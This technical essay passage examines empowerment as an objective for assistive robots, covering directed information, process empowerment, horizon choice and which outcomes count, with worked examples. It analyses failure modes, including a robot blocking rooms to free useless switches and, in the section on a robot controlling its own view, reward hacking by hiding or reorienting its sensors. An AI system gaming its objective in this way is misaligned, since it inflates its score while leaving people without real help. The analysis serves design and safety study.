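After seeing how much transfer empowerment rose when the robot copied the person's movements, Salge and Polani called for "reactive" action sequences, in which agents can keep responding to each other within the horizon.

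### Directed information

Counting strategies soon becomes laborious. Two rounds of the lamp game allow only 4 fixed sequences of presses but 64 strategies, because the second press can depend on both lamps. Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with pointing out that directed information, a quantity James Massey introduced in 1990, could simplify the calculation, and with showing in an example that feedback increases empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats the directed-information definition as the right starting point because it is more general.

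Ordinary mutual information is misleading when people react to what they see. Suppose the buttons are disconnected, but the person still presses whichever one matches the lamp. The presses and the lamps then share 1 bit of mutual information because the lamps influence the person, even though the presses have no effect on anything.

Directed information leaves out that influence by going through the events in order. At each step, it measures how much the person's actions so far tell about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already told. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add up these amounts and define human empowerment as the largest possible total:

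The person's empowerment in state s is E_H(s) = max of Σ over t = 1, …, T of I(A_H,1, …, A_H,t ; S_t | S_0, …, S_(t−1)). Each term is the information, in bits, that the person's actions up to step t carry about the state S_t, given the earlier states. The total over T steps is at most T log2 |A_H|, where |A_H| is the number of actions available to the person at each step.

The maximum is over all ways of choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far, and |A_H| is the number of actions available at each step. The bound holds because one choice among |A_H| actions can carry at most log2 |A_H| bits. In the lamp game with disconnected buttons, the total is 0.

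This definition also differs from the 2005 one in that it counts the person's influence on the whole trajectory, not only on the final state. Going left and then right, for example, now counts as a different outcome from standing still. On an open grid, a person with five actions can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gave 3.70 bits under the earlier definition. But each of the 25 action sequences produces a different series of positions, so the new score is log2 25, or 4.64 bits, which is exactly the bound.

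Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe their version as the most generous measure of the influence a person has. The lamp game shows how generous it is. If the person has to press a button before the lamp lights up, they have no control over whether the door opens. Yet anyone who later looks at the record of the lamp and the door can work out which button the person pressed, so the directed information is 1 bit. This result can be defended on the grounds that the other button would have had the opposite effect each time, but the person could not have used that fact to get through the door. This is a serious flaw if the measure is used to check whether a robot has left a person in control.

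### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, offer another closed-loop definition. They too let each action depend on what the agent has done and seen so far, but they keep the final state as the only output:

process empowerment = max of I(A_1, …, A_T, S_1, …, S_(T−1) ; S_T | s).

The main demonstration is a grid world called the Windy Bridge. A bridge three cells long connects a narrow strip on the left to a large open area on the right. There is water on both sides of the bridge, and an agent that falls in has zero empowerment. At each step, the wind may carry the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of its intended one.

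Under the open-loop definition, empowerment falls as the agent moves onto the bridge and recovers only after the halfway point, because many of the fixed action sequences continue wherever the wind blows the agent and end in the water. An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays on the left. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge because the strategies in its calculation can correct for the wind, so an agent that follows this measure crosses. The two measures are equal without wind. Both fall as the wind grows stronger, but the open-loop measure falls faster.

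The bridge example tests a single agent, and Tiomkin and colleagues leave the full multi-agent case to later work. Still, it suggests how an assistant could go wrong. A robot that used open-loop empowerment to score an unsteady person's position on a staircase would assume that they never reach for the banister. It would underestimate what they can manage and might keep them off the stairs.

Process empowerment has the drawback of including the effects of chance, as Tiomkin and colleagues point out, because the intermediate states appear alongside the actions. They describe an alternative that would drop those states from the logarithm in the formula, but chose the present version because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute it. Suppose the person in the lamp game can only press the left button. The door then opens when the left lamp happens to light up, and the person has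 no influence over it. Process empowerment is still 1 bit, all of it due to chance, because the lamp and the press together determine the door's final state.

| What the person can do | Press fixed in advance, to the door | Strategy, to the door | Directed information, to the whole trajectory | Process empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the lamp, then press either button | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Press either button, but only before the lamp lights up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
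| See the lamp, but press only the left button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The person controls the door only in the first row, and only the strategy column matches this in every row. The open-loop score misses control the person has, and the two more convenient closed-loop scores can indicate control where there is none. The second error seems worse for an assistant, since a robot could get a high score while a lamp, rather than the person, determines what happens to the door. In a world with little randomness the errors are small, and either of these closed-loop scores would probably be adequate.

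### What people could do and what they do

All the definitions so far take a maximum over the person's possible behaviour. Myers and colleagues instead use the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state when both the person and the robot follow their actual policies. Their effective empowerment sums this over the states the two visit, discounting later ones, so the robot has a reason to act now to bring the person to a better position later.

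Myers and colleagues explain empowerment with a geometric picture. Each action the person could take gives a probability distribution over future states. If there are only three possible states, each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The points for the different actions and all their mixtures form a polygon inside the triangle, or a polytope when there are more states. If the person's actions make little difference, the points lie close together and the polytope is small. If a robot moves an obstacle out of the way, some of the points move apart and the polytope grows. They say the robot should try to make the polytope as large as possible.

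The picture fits channel capacity well, but it does not quite fit effective empowerment. Myers and colleagues state that the mutual information equals the distance from the average distribution to the furthest one that the person's actions can produce. They measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which says how many bits a distribution differs from a reference distribution. But mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action:

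I(A_H ; S⁺ | s) = Σ over a_H of pi_H(a_H | s) D(p(S⁺ | s, a_H) ‖ p(S⁺ | s)),

where S⁺ is the later state, pi_H is the person's actual policy and D is the divergence. An average equals the largest value only if every action that the person ever takes is at that largest distance. This is exactly the condition under which the person's behaviour attains the channel's capacity.

Suppose a person can freely choose between two doors and takes the front door 90 per cent of the time. The distribution for the front door is 0.15 bits from the average, and the one for the back door is 3.32 bits away. The mutual information is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. The largest distance, 3.32 bits, is more than three times the 1-bit capacity of a channel with two outcomes, and it would grow if the person used the back door even less. The slip doesn't affect the paper's training method, which estimates the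 average, but it does mean that the size of the polytope is a poor guide to what the robot is maximising. The doors lead to the same two places whatever the person's habits, so the polytope stays the same when a change in those habits changes the mutual information.

### The cost of scoring habits

Nothing hinders the person with the two doors. Their channel capacity is 1 bit, but their effective empowerment is less than half a bit, only because they have a favourite door. Someone who presses the two blind buttons equally often, but whose robot swaps one signal in ten, has an effective empowerment of 0.53 bits, which is almost the same. Effective empowerment therefore can't distinguish a settled habit from an unreliable robot, although only the person with the unreliable robot needs help.

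A more predictable person scores still lower. Someone who takes the front door 99 per cent of the time scores 0.08 bits, and someone who always takes it scores zero, while someone who chooses by tossing a coin scores the full 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that a person who pursues a given goal without any randomness generates no directed information, however well things go. If people's habits respond to what the robot does, the robot could raise the score without giving the person any new options, by making the favourite door slightly inconvenient so that the person used both doors equally.

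Myers and colleagues accept this for a practical reason. To calculate capacity, a robot needs a model of what would happen if the person behaved in ways they never do, but it can observe only what the person actually does. On a grid, the designer can write down the rules, but in a real kitchen, a robot that has never seen anyone open a particular cupboard has little basis for predicting what would happen if someone did.

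The other argument for measuring empowerment from a person's actual behaviour is that it reflects the options they use. If a person opens two cupboards equally often and a robot unlocks eight more that the person never opens, capacity rises from 1 bit to 3.32 bits, while effective empowerment stays at 1 bit. A robot that maximised capacity could keep unlocking cupboards that the person never opens. This advantage of effective empowerment partly answers the objection that channel capacity has nothing to do with people's goals.

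The argument is strongest when the person's purposes vary over time, or when the robot serves many people who want different things. If a person wants tea on half the mornings and coffee on the others, the variation in their behaviour reflects what they want, and a robot that protects this variation will keep both drinks available. The argument is weakest for options that matter because of rare events. A fire exit that someone uses on one visit in a thousand adds about 0.01 bits to their effective empowerment, so a robot could block it with boxes and barely lower its score. Under channel capacity, the same exit counts as much as the front door. A designer who wants the robot to keep such exits clear has good reason to prefer capacity, even though the robot will then need to model actions it has hardly ever seen the person take.

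## Choosing how far ahead to look

The designer of an empowerment-maximising assistant must choose the horizon T, which Salge and Polani call the central free parameter of the calculation. This choice can determine whether the assistant has any reason to help.

Suppose a person stands in the middle of a closed corridor five cells long. A door at one end, which only the robot can open, leads to a long passage. At each step the person can move one cell or stay put, and the state is the person's position.

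| Horizon | Cells within reach, door closed | Cells within reach, door open | Gain from opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.26 bits |
| 10 | 5 | 13 | 1.38 bits |

At horizon 2 the robot has no reason to open the door, because two steps only take the person to the end of the corridor. If the person moves one cell towards the door, opening it adds 0.32 bits, because they can then reach five cells instead of four, and the robot will open it. So a short horizon does little harm when the robot is already at the door and the door opens at once, but if the lock takes a minute to turn, the person has to wait.

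A one-step horizon is too short for almost any assistant. Salge and colleagues point out that, at this horizon, someone locked in a room with walls one step away has the same empowerment as someone in an open field.

### Restrictions that pay off later

Salge and Polani think a short horizon is enough for a robot to keep out of people's way and to stop a bullet or a fall into a pit. But they think a robot with a short horizon will misjudge restrictions that reduce a person's options now to keep options open later. They compare such restrictions to environmental laws, which limit what people may do in the short term to prevent long-term damage.

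Suppose unrestricted fishing gives a villager eight options a season for three seasons, after which the fish are gone and one option is left. A quota gives the villager four options every season. At any horizon up to three seasons, unrestricted fishing scores 3 bits and the quota scores 2, so a robot would help the villager get around the quota. From the fourth season on, unrestricted fishing scores 0 and the quota still scores 2. The formula allows a horizon that long, but Salge and Polani say that using one in practice will require better methods for long time scales.

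### What a long horizon costs

The most obvious drawback of a longer horizon is the computation it requires. With |A| actions per step and a horizon of T steps, there are |A|^T sequences to consider, so five actions give 125 sequences at horizon 3 and about 95 trillion at horizon 20. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) reduces the number by holding each action constant for several steps. In the corridor, a person with three actions has 59,049 sequences at horizon 10, but only nine if they must hold each action for five steps. Opening the door still increases their empowerment, now by 0.74 bits, because the coarser actions lead to five end positions with the door open and three with it closed.

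Errors in the robot's model also build up as it looks further ahead. Suppose the person can set a switch only once, at the start, and the model gives the switch a 2 per cent chance of flipping by itself at each step. Under this model, the person's empowerment is 0.86 bits when measured one step later, 0.35 bits after ten steps and 0.01 bits after fifty. A robot that looks fifty steps ahead therefore has almost no reason to protect the person's choice, even if the real switch never flips by itself.

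Looking too far ahead is a problem even with unlimited computing power and a perfect model. Once the horizon is long enough for the person to reach every state from every other, all states have the same score. A closed three-by-three grid is a small example.

| Horizon | Corner | Middle of a side | Centre | Centre minus corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.74 bits |
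| 2 | 2.58 bits | 2.81 bits | 3.17 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 3 | 3.00 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 4 or more | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 0 bits |

Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a maze of 100 cells, where every position has an empowerment of log2 100, or 6.64 bits, at horizon 100. They call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

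With a long horizon, an assistant can therefore obstruct a person without lowering their score. In the closed corridor, a robot could pin the person in place for eight of the next ten steps without changing their score at horizon 10, because two free steps are enough to reach all five cells. A long horizon captures permanent losses well but delays poorly, and delays are much of what makes a robot annoying to live with.

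Scores based on whole trajectories, like the directed-information version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, do not converge in this way. On the small grid, the centre scores 0.74 bits more than the corner at horizon 1, and the gap grows towards 1 bit at longer horizons. Pinning the person would lower the score at any horizon. But this version also accumulates influence that nobody wants as the horizon grows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare a robot that lets a person flip seven irrelevant switches with one that lets them reach any of four goals. The robot offering the switches scores higher by 0.68 bits at horizon 1, 5.30 bits at horizon 3 and 24.6 bits at horizon 10.

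### Looking at many times at once

Instead of fixing T, a designer can pick the moment at random. Myers and colleagues do this for effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*: the later state comes K steps after the person's action, where K follows a geometric distribution. If one counts from the next step,

P(K = k) = (1 − γ) γ^(k−1).

The average delay is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps when γ = 0.9. With that setting, about a fifth of the draws fall within the first two steps and about a third fall beyond the tenth. The delay has no upper limit, so the score does not exclude outcomes for being too far ahead.

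This score can still fall toward zero as γ approaches 1. The sampled state moves so far into the future that, in a world where the person keeps returning to every state, it no longer depends on what they do now. For the switch that flips by itself, the score drops from 0.40 bits at γ = 0.9 to 0.03 bits at γ = 0.99. This is awkward for Myers and colleagues' theorem about people's rewards, which applies only when γ is close to 1.

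Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, calculate a separate capacity for each horizon and add them up with decreasing weights. If E_n is empowerment at horizon n, their discounted empowerment is

E_1 + λE_2 + λ²E_3 + …,

continuing to the length of the episode. In the corridor, with λ = 0.9 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1, opening the door is worth about 1.1 bits. This approach treats timing more generously than a random moment does. A weighted average of the separate capacities can never be lower than the capacity at a moment drawn with the same weights, because knowing when an outcome occurred can only make it easier to tell which actions led to it.

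Schneider and colleagues also tested how much the horizon matters. They trained agents to seek their own empowerment in a grid world, then trained them further to reach each possible goal. Agents that started with a very short or very long horizon learned the goals less efficiently than those that started with an intermediate one. At 32 steps, scores were almost uniform across the grid. Discounted empowerment did best, and the choice of λ hardly mattered.

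The small grid shows a possible reason. The centre's score exceeds the corner's by 0.74 + 0.58λ + 0.17λ² bits, so it is higher whatever λ is, and horizons at which the scores have converged add nothing to the difference. An assistant's designer shouldn't rely on the ranking being the same for every λ. In the fishing example, the discounted sum is higher for unrestricted fishing when λ is below 0.69 and higher for the quota when λ is above it. The experiment also concerned agents acting for themselves, and it compared horizons in only one grid world.

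### Horizon, discount and greed

The horizon inside the score sets how far ahead the person's influence counts. It is easily confused with how far ahead the robot plans, which is a separate choice. A robot that plans also needs a discount, which sets how much the person's score at later moments counts compared with their score now. A greedy robot doesn't plan and takes the action that leads to the best-scoring next state, which amounts to a discount of zero.

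Suppose the robot in the corridor example is three steps from the door, and the score is calculated as if the robot will stand still after its next move.

| Horizon in the score | Greedy robot | Robot that plans with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Has no reason to go to the door | Has no reason to go while it expects the person to stay in the middle |
| 10 | Has no reason to go, because no single step changes the score | Walks to the door and opens it |

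A long horizon does not make a greedy robot walk across the room. Patience makes up for a short horizon only if the robot also predicts that the person will approach the door.

Salge and Polani describe two extremes. In greedy choice, the robot scores only the states it could reach next, which takes little computation. At the other extreme, it scores every state of the world and plans a route to the best one, which is infeasible in general. Reinforcement learning with a discount lies between the two.

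Myers and colleagues use the letter γ both for the random moment inside the score and for the discount on later scores. In an appendix, they vary the discount the assistant uses in planning, setting it to 0 in the learning algorithm instead of the usual 0.9. The resulting greedy assistant "vastly underperforms" the usual one. A likely reason is that help often takes several moves to have any effect. In their block world, the assistant shifts blocks one step at a time, and the early moves may not free anyone.

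Heitzig and Potham give the two discounts separate symbols. Their measure of a person's power uses the probability that the person would reach each of many possible goals, multiplied by γ_h for every step it takes. A second factor, γ_r, sets how much weight the robot gives to the person's power at later times. One of their examples shows that γ_h affects the robot's choice even when γ_r is zero. A person tells the robot to do A or B but makes a mistake one time in ten, both when giving the order and when confirming it. At γ_h = 0.99, asking for confirmation once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, so the robot asks. At γ_h = 0.9, asking lowers it from 0.81 to 0.77, so the robot obeys at once.

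Adding up scores over time can also change which robot policy looks best. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that they compare scores at one fixed state, whereas a deployed robot would combine scores over all the states its policy visits. Suppose one way of tidying an office gives a person 3 bits at their desk and 1 bit in the hallway, while another gives them 2 bits at the desk and 3 in the hallway. If the person is at the desk now, the first way scores higher. But if they spend four-fifths of their time in the hallway and the rest at the desk, the first way averages 1.4 bits and the second 2.8. A designer probably wants the average, but calculating it requires predicting where the person will go, which scoring a single state does not.

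### Setting the horizon

Jung and colleagues chose their horizons informally, by finding the shortest one that produced the effect they wanted in each experiment. That is reasonable for balancing a pendulum, because anyone can see whether it has fallen. The designer of an assistant would do better to list the harms and aids that the robot must respond to, and work out how long each takes to affect what the person can do. A robot standing in the way matters after one step, and the corridor door after three. Such a list would have shown, before the companion in the dungeon game shot its own player, that looking two moves ahead was not enough.

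T should be at least as long as the longest delay on the list. The designer should then check that the scores of different states haven't converged at that horizon, and that the robot would choose the same actions if T were somewhat shorter or longer. Suppose the robot in the corridor has time either to open the door or to unlock a one-cell alcove beside the person.

| Horizon | Gain from unlocking the alcove | Gain from opening the door |
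|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 0.26 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 4 | 0.26 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 10 | 0.26 bits | 1.38 bits |

At a horizon of three steps, the door affects the result, but the two actions tie. The other action wins at two steps, and the door wins at four or more. A designer who chose six could be fairly confident that the robot's behaviour didn't depend on the exact number. They would have to repeat the test after changing the length of a time step or the noise in the model, because neither is independent of the horizon, as Jung and colleagues warn.

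Sometimes no single horizon will work for everything on the list. If the list includes both a robot blocking a doorway for a few seconds and a lock that takes an hour to open, a horizon long enough for the lock may give no weight to the blocked doorway. The designer can then calculate the score at two horizons, or use a discounted sum and test whether the robot's choices are stable as λ changes. For something as slow as the loss of a fish stock, the robot probably can't calculate reliably over a long enough horizon, so the designer will have to give it the fishing quota as a rule.

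## Choosing which differences between outcomes count

After fixing the channel and the horizon, the designer must still choose which differences between outcomes affect the score. This choice is called the state abstraction. In the grid examples, the state was the person's position, so two situations with the person in the same cell counted as one outcome, whatever else had changed. A real room also contains lamps, doors and dust, and the person's actions affect all of them. Much of the designer's judgement about what is worth protecting goes into the state abstraction, although the formula has no term for value.

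### What the sensors leave out

For example, a person stands on an open grid next to a box they can push, and the score is based on the outcomes they can reach within two steps. If only the person's position counts, there are 13 outcomes, one for each cell they can reach. If the box's position also counts, there are 16, because the person can reach three of those cells with the box in either of two positions. For instance, they can end up back where they started with the box either pushed or not.

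| What the robot does | Person's position only | Positions of person and box |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box where it is | 3.70 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Takes the box away | 3.70 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Bolts the box to the floor | 3.46 bits | 3.46 bits |

The person can do the same things under either list. But a robot that scores only the person's position has no reason to prefer leaving the box to removing it, while a robot that also scores the box's position will leave it for the person to push. If the box is bolted down, the score is the same under both lists, because nobody can move the box and its position carries no information about what the person did. Salge and colleagues show the same pattern in maps of a grid with a box at its centre. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, a 2024 primer, states the general rule that information counts only if it is both actionable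 and perceivable.

When the agent is a person, the designer has to decide what counts as perceivable by modelling the person's senses. Salge and Polani discuss this choice under the name "partial sensor empowerment" and treat it as a second, less obvious parameter alongside the horizon. Leaving out sensors makes the calculation much faster, but it also changes what the robot will protect. If the model includes only position sensors, the robot protects the person's mobility, and adding visual sensors can lead it to protect access to different views as well. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, recommend deliberately selecting sensors to focus empowerment on chosen aspects of the world.

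Someone who cannot leave their bed has 0 bits of empowerment when it is measured by position, whatever a robot does. If they can turn their head towards a window, a door or a television, they have 1.58 bits when it is measured by view. A robot that draws a curtain all the way round the bed reduces this to 0. A robot that hangs a poster over the window leaves it at 1.58, because the poster still looks different from the door and the television. Measuring by view therefore protects the variety of what a person can see, but the designer would need to add a further distinction to protect the view outside.

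Salge and Polani note that evolution tends to remove sensors an animal has no use for, whereas a robot usually has more sensors than it needs. They suggest selecting the sensors associated with "capabilities worth preserving". This is sensible, but the formula gives no way to identify those capabilities.

Counting every difference between outcomes does not solve the problem. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different sensor reading, so the agent scores the same everywhere. If the list of outcomes for the person walled in by four boxes also recorded which way they had tried to step, they would score 2.32 bits one step ahead. Someone in an open field scores the same, so a robot using that list would have no reason to move a box.

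### When both parties sense everything

Human empowerment and transfer empowerment differ only in whose sensors supply the output. If the person and the robot can both sense the whole world, the two scores are always equal, so weighting them separately has the same effect as giving one of them the combined weight.

This happens easily in a simulation, where a programmer can give every agent access to the full state. Salge and Polani avoided it in their two-dimensional worlds by limiting the person's sensors to the person's position and the robot's sensors to the robot's. They want to keep the scores separate because they expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment.

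Another benefit of restricting the robot's sensors to its own position is that transfer empowerment is above zero only if the person's actions affect where the robot goes. A camera pointed at the person would register each of their five possible moves directly, so transfer empowerment would be 2.32 bits one step ahead even if the robot never responded to anything.

### A matrix that selects what counts

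Shah and colleagues express the choice of sensors as a matrix. They describe the state as a column of numbers X, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and define the sensed output as

Y = CX.

Each row of the matrix C picks out one component of the state or a combination of several. Y is the full state if C is the identity matrix, and only the first component if C = (1 0).

They then approximate the effect of small actions as linear and assume normally distributed noise. Let F be the matrix of effects that the actions have on the later state, Σ the covariance of the actions and N the covariance of the sensor noise. In bits, empowerment is approximately

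max over Σ of ½ log2 ( |C F Σ Fᵀ Cᵀ + N| / |N| ),

where the bars stand for determinants and the total variance of the actions has a fixed limit.

Suppose a person controls a wheelchair and a spinning desk toy. One unit of effort moves the wheelchair by 1 unit or turns the toy by 2, each has noise with a variance of 1, and the total variance of effort can be at most 3. With the full state as output, the person has 2.09 bits of empowerment. If a robot jams the wheelchair, the toy alone still provides 1.85 bits, so the robot's score falls by only 0.24. With C = (1 0), which registers only the wheelchair, jamming it lowers the score from 1 bit to 0.

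The entries of C can take values other than zero and one, so a designer can give a difference less weight without removing it. For example, if the designer keeps both components but multiplies the toy's component by 0.1, its signal becomes small compared with the noise, and jamming the wheelchair reduces the person's empowerment by 0.92 bits.

In both experiments, Shah and colleagues set C to register only an agent's own angle or heading. A simulated flock of 125 such agents, each maximising its own empowerment, split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, which they use as a contrast, agents sought variety in what they would see and flew together in one direction. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensors matters. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their actions and methods of calculation, so the comparison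 doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

### Merging outcomes

Treating two outcomes as one can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let Z be the merged outcome, which depends only on the final state S_T. For any way of choosing the actions,

I(A_H ; S_T | s) = I(A_H ; Z | s) + I(A_H ; S_T | Z, s).

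The last term is the information about the actions that the merge discards. It cannot be negative, so the merged outcome never carries more information about the actions than the original one. This is true for every distribution over actions, so merging cannot increase the maximum either.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the ordinary form of the inequality can fail when the person reacts to events, because the person's actions are then partly effects of earlier states. In the lamp game with disconnected buttons, the person presses the button that matches the lamp, but the presses affect nothing, so the directed information is 0. If the designer deletes the lighting of the lamp from the record but keeps a later note of which lamp it was, the presses predict the note and the score rises to 1 bit. The designer can prevent this by calculating the score only over strategies that react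 to what the merged record contains.

Merging is useful because it lowers some scores more than others and can therefore change which robot policy comes out ahead.

### Seven useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' toggle board is the clearest case. A person stands in a hub with four rooms, and their goal is to enter one particular room. There is also a board of seven two-position switches, which don't affect any of the goals. At each step, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait, and the score is based on the next three steps.

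The robot can either let the switches work and block every room, or open every room and freeze the switches. The world is deterministic, so the score is the logarithm of the number of different trajectories the person can produce.

If the robot frees the switches, the person can flip one of the seven switches or change nothing at each step, which gives eight distinguishable choices. Three steps give 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits, but the person cannot reach any goal.

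If the robot opens the rooms, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, after which they stay there. They can also remain in the hub throughout. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. The person is certain to be able to reach their goal, whichever it is.

A robot that maximises the score therefore frees the switches. With m switches, N rooms and T steps, the score is T log2(m + 1) for the switches and log2(NT + 1) for the rooms, so the useless board's lead can grow without limit.

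If all the switch settings are merged into one outcome, the score measures only the person's location. With the rooms blocked, the person can produce only one trajectory, staying in the hub, so the score falls from 9 bits to 0. The score with the rooms open is still 3.70 bits, because the switches never moved in that case, so open rooms now rank above blocked ones.

| Differences the score registers | Switches work, rooms blocked | Rooms open, switches frozen |
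|---|---|---|
| Location and seven switches at every step | 9.00 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Location and two switches at every step | 4.75 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Location and one switch at every step | 3.00 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Location alone at every step | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Final location and final setting of seven switches | 6.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Final location alone | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

The middle rows show that the robot blocks the rooms even if the designer leaves only two useless switches on the list. At a horizon of five steps, one switch is enough, because it provides 5 bits while the rooms provide 4.39. Scoring only final states narrows the margin but doesn't solve the problem.

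Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built this world to prove that the failure can happen. The failure depends on the robot having to choose between freeing the switches and opening the doors. In an ordinary room, a robot could often do both, and would score highest by doing so, but it has to choose when its time is limited. The researchers also give a reason to expect many irrelevant differences outside constructed examples: people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is.

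Merging the switch settings still lets the switches' other effects count. If flipping one unlocked a room within the three steps, the person's location would reflect this. The designer can therefore leave out things that matter only as a means, provided their consequences occur within the horizon.

### Two lists from the same project

Du and colleagues used different lists in their two experiments. In the grid world, they counted the final positions of both the person and the blocks. This rewards the robot for freeing the person, but it also rewards the robot for adding variety by moving blocks. If the person is still walled in and the robot could leave a nearby loose block in any of five cells, there are five possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits. A free person among blocks that stay put has the same score one step ahead. Counting only the person's position would give 0 bits for the walled-in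 person and 2.32 for the free one, which is much closer to what an assistant needs.

In the flying task, the state included the lander's position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and contact with the ground. Du and colleagues used the variance of only the final position, across ten random flights, as a proxy for empowerment. This rewards states from which different thrusts take the lander to widely separated places. Speed and tilt matter only if they affect where it ends up, so a pilot's ability to choose between a gentle and a violent landing on the same spot adds nothing to the measure.

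A craft that has landed can no longer reach most of the positions it could reach in flight, which helps explain why the software copilot tended to hover when the empowerment term had too much weight. Adding ground contact to the outcomes that count would give some value to being able to land, but it would not reward completing the landing, because a craft just above the ground can still either land or fly on, and landing ends that choice.

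### A robot that controls its own view

The list is less secure if the robot can change it. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues assume that the person and the robot share a state space. They warn that a robot able to restrict the information in its own observations might engage in reward hacking, raising its score without doing what the designer intended.

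By the data-processing inequality, discarding information about the outcome cannot raise the score, but discarding information about the present can. Effective empowerment measures how much the person's action helps predict a later state when the current state is already known. If the robot can see from the morning sky whether it will rain, the person's decision to take an umbrella adds no information about the weather. If the robot avoids looking at the sky and checks the weather at noon, the umbrella becomes a good predictor of rain. If it rains on half of all days and the person is always right, the estimated influence rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the person has no effect on the weather.

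The robot could also turn its camera away from a door it has left locked and towards a row of switches. The designer can rule out both tricks by calculating the score from a fixed set of sensors that the robot cannot move, cover or switch off.

### The values in the list

Choosing which differences count requires assumptions about what people want, which is a problem for anyone who chose empowerment to avoid them. Treating outcomes that differ only in their switch settings as the same assumes that nobody cares how the switches are set. If one of the switches controls a bedside lamp, that assumption is wrong, and a robot that counts only differences in location would disconnect the lamp for the smallest gain in mobility.

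One reply is that a designer needs to know less to say which capacities matter than to infer one person's goal. On the toggle board, the designer only needs to know that people want to enter rooms and don't care about the switches. Identifying which of the four rooms a particular person wants would take another 2 bits, and the answer might change. Heitzig and Potham make a related argument for their measure, which starts from a list of possible goals. They expect that statistical data about human goals, of the kind used to train language models, would be enough to compile the list. The robot would then need no data about a particular person's possible goals, which should reduce the risk from getting them wrong.

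The reply is right about how much the designer has to know. Other people can also inspect a list of capacities before the robot acts. But compiling one is not easy. Heitzig and Potham themselves cite the difficulty of listing "fundamental capabilities" when they discuss an approach to AI ethics based on people's freedoms.

A general list also works worst for unusual people, and people whose abilities differ from the average are among those most likely to need an assistant. The person who cannot leave their bed, for example, gets no help from a robot that registers only position. To serve such people, the designer has to learn about them individually. This is still easier than inferring a goal from each movement, because abilities and lasting interests change slowly, but it gives up part of the advantage that the reply claims.

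Even a complete list of outcomes involves judging how much each one matters. Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to stand in the way of a family that decides to have a child, even though the family will then have fewer choices of where to go on holiday. If the list contains only holiday destinations, having the child counts only as a loss. The designer could add the things parents can do with a child, but would then have to decide how finely to divide them. Splitting family life into a hundred outcomes and travel into ten gives family life much more weight than the reverse would. An assistant with such a list can still be goal-agnostic, since it has no belief about the family's goal, but its score depends on a judgement about what is valuable.

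### Testing a list

A designer can find many of these assumptions before deploying the robot by naming changes the person would not care about and checking that they don't change the score. Adding an eighth useless switch to the working board raises the full score from 9 bits to 9.51, so the list that includes every switch fails this test. The person can help with the test, because people often find it easier to say that they don't care about a switch than to say what they will want next week.

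The changes should be ones the robot can bring about. If a person can always wiggle their toes while doing anything else, counting toe movements adds the same amount to every score and does not affect the robot's choices.

A list that merges everything into one outcome would pass this test, so the designer also needs to name changes that the person would mind and check that they lower the score. Suppose one of the seven switches controls the bedside lamp. At the start, all four rooms are open, the lamp switch works, and the robot has frozen the other six switches. The table shows how the score over three steps changes under three lists.

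| What the robot does | Location and every switch | Location alone | Location and lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frees one useless switch | +1.13 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Disconnects the lamp | −1.47 bits | 0 bits | −1.47 bits |
| Blocks all four rooms | −2.17 bits | −3.70 bits | −2.17 bits |

Only the list with location and lamp passes on all three changes, but it may still give the lamp the wrong weight. With a horizon of five steps, a robot that had to choose between the lamp and the rooms would keep the lamp, because the lamp provides 5 bits and the rooms provide 4.39. The designer should include such forced choices in the test, ask the person which they would rather keep, and repeat the test whenever the horizon changes.

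## Computing or estimating the score

Once the designer has fixed the channel, the horizon and the outcomes that count, the person's empowerment in each state is a definite number, but outside small grids nobody can calculate it exactly, so a robot has to work from an estimate. The pattern of the errors matters more than their average size. An estimate that is 1 bit too low in every state still ranks the states correctly, but if it is 1 bit too high in a few states, the robot will head for them because it can't distinguish the error from real influence.

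### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

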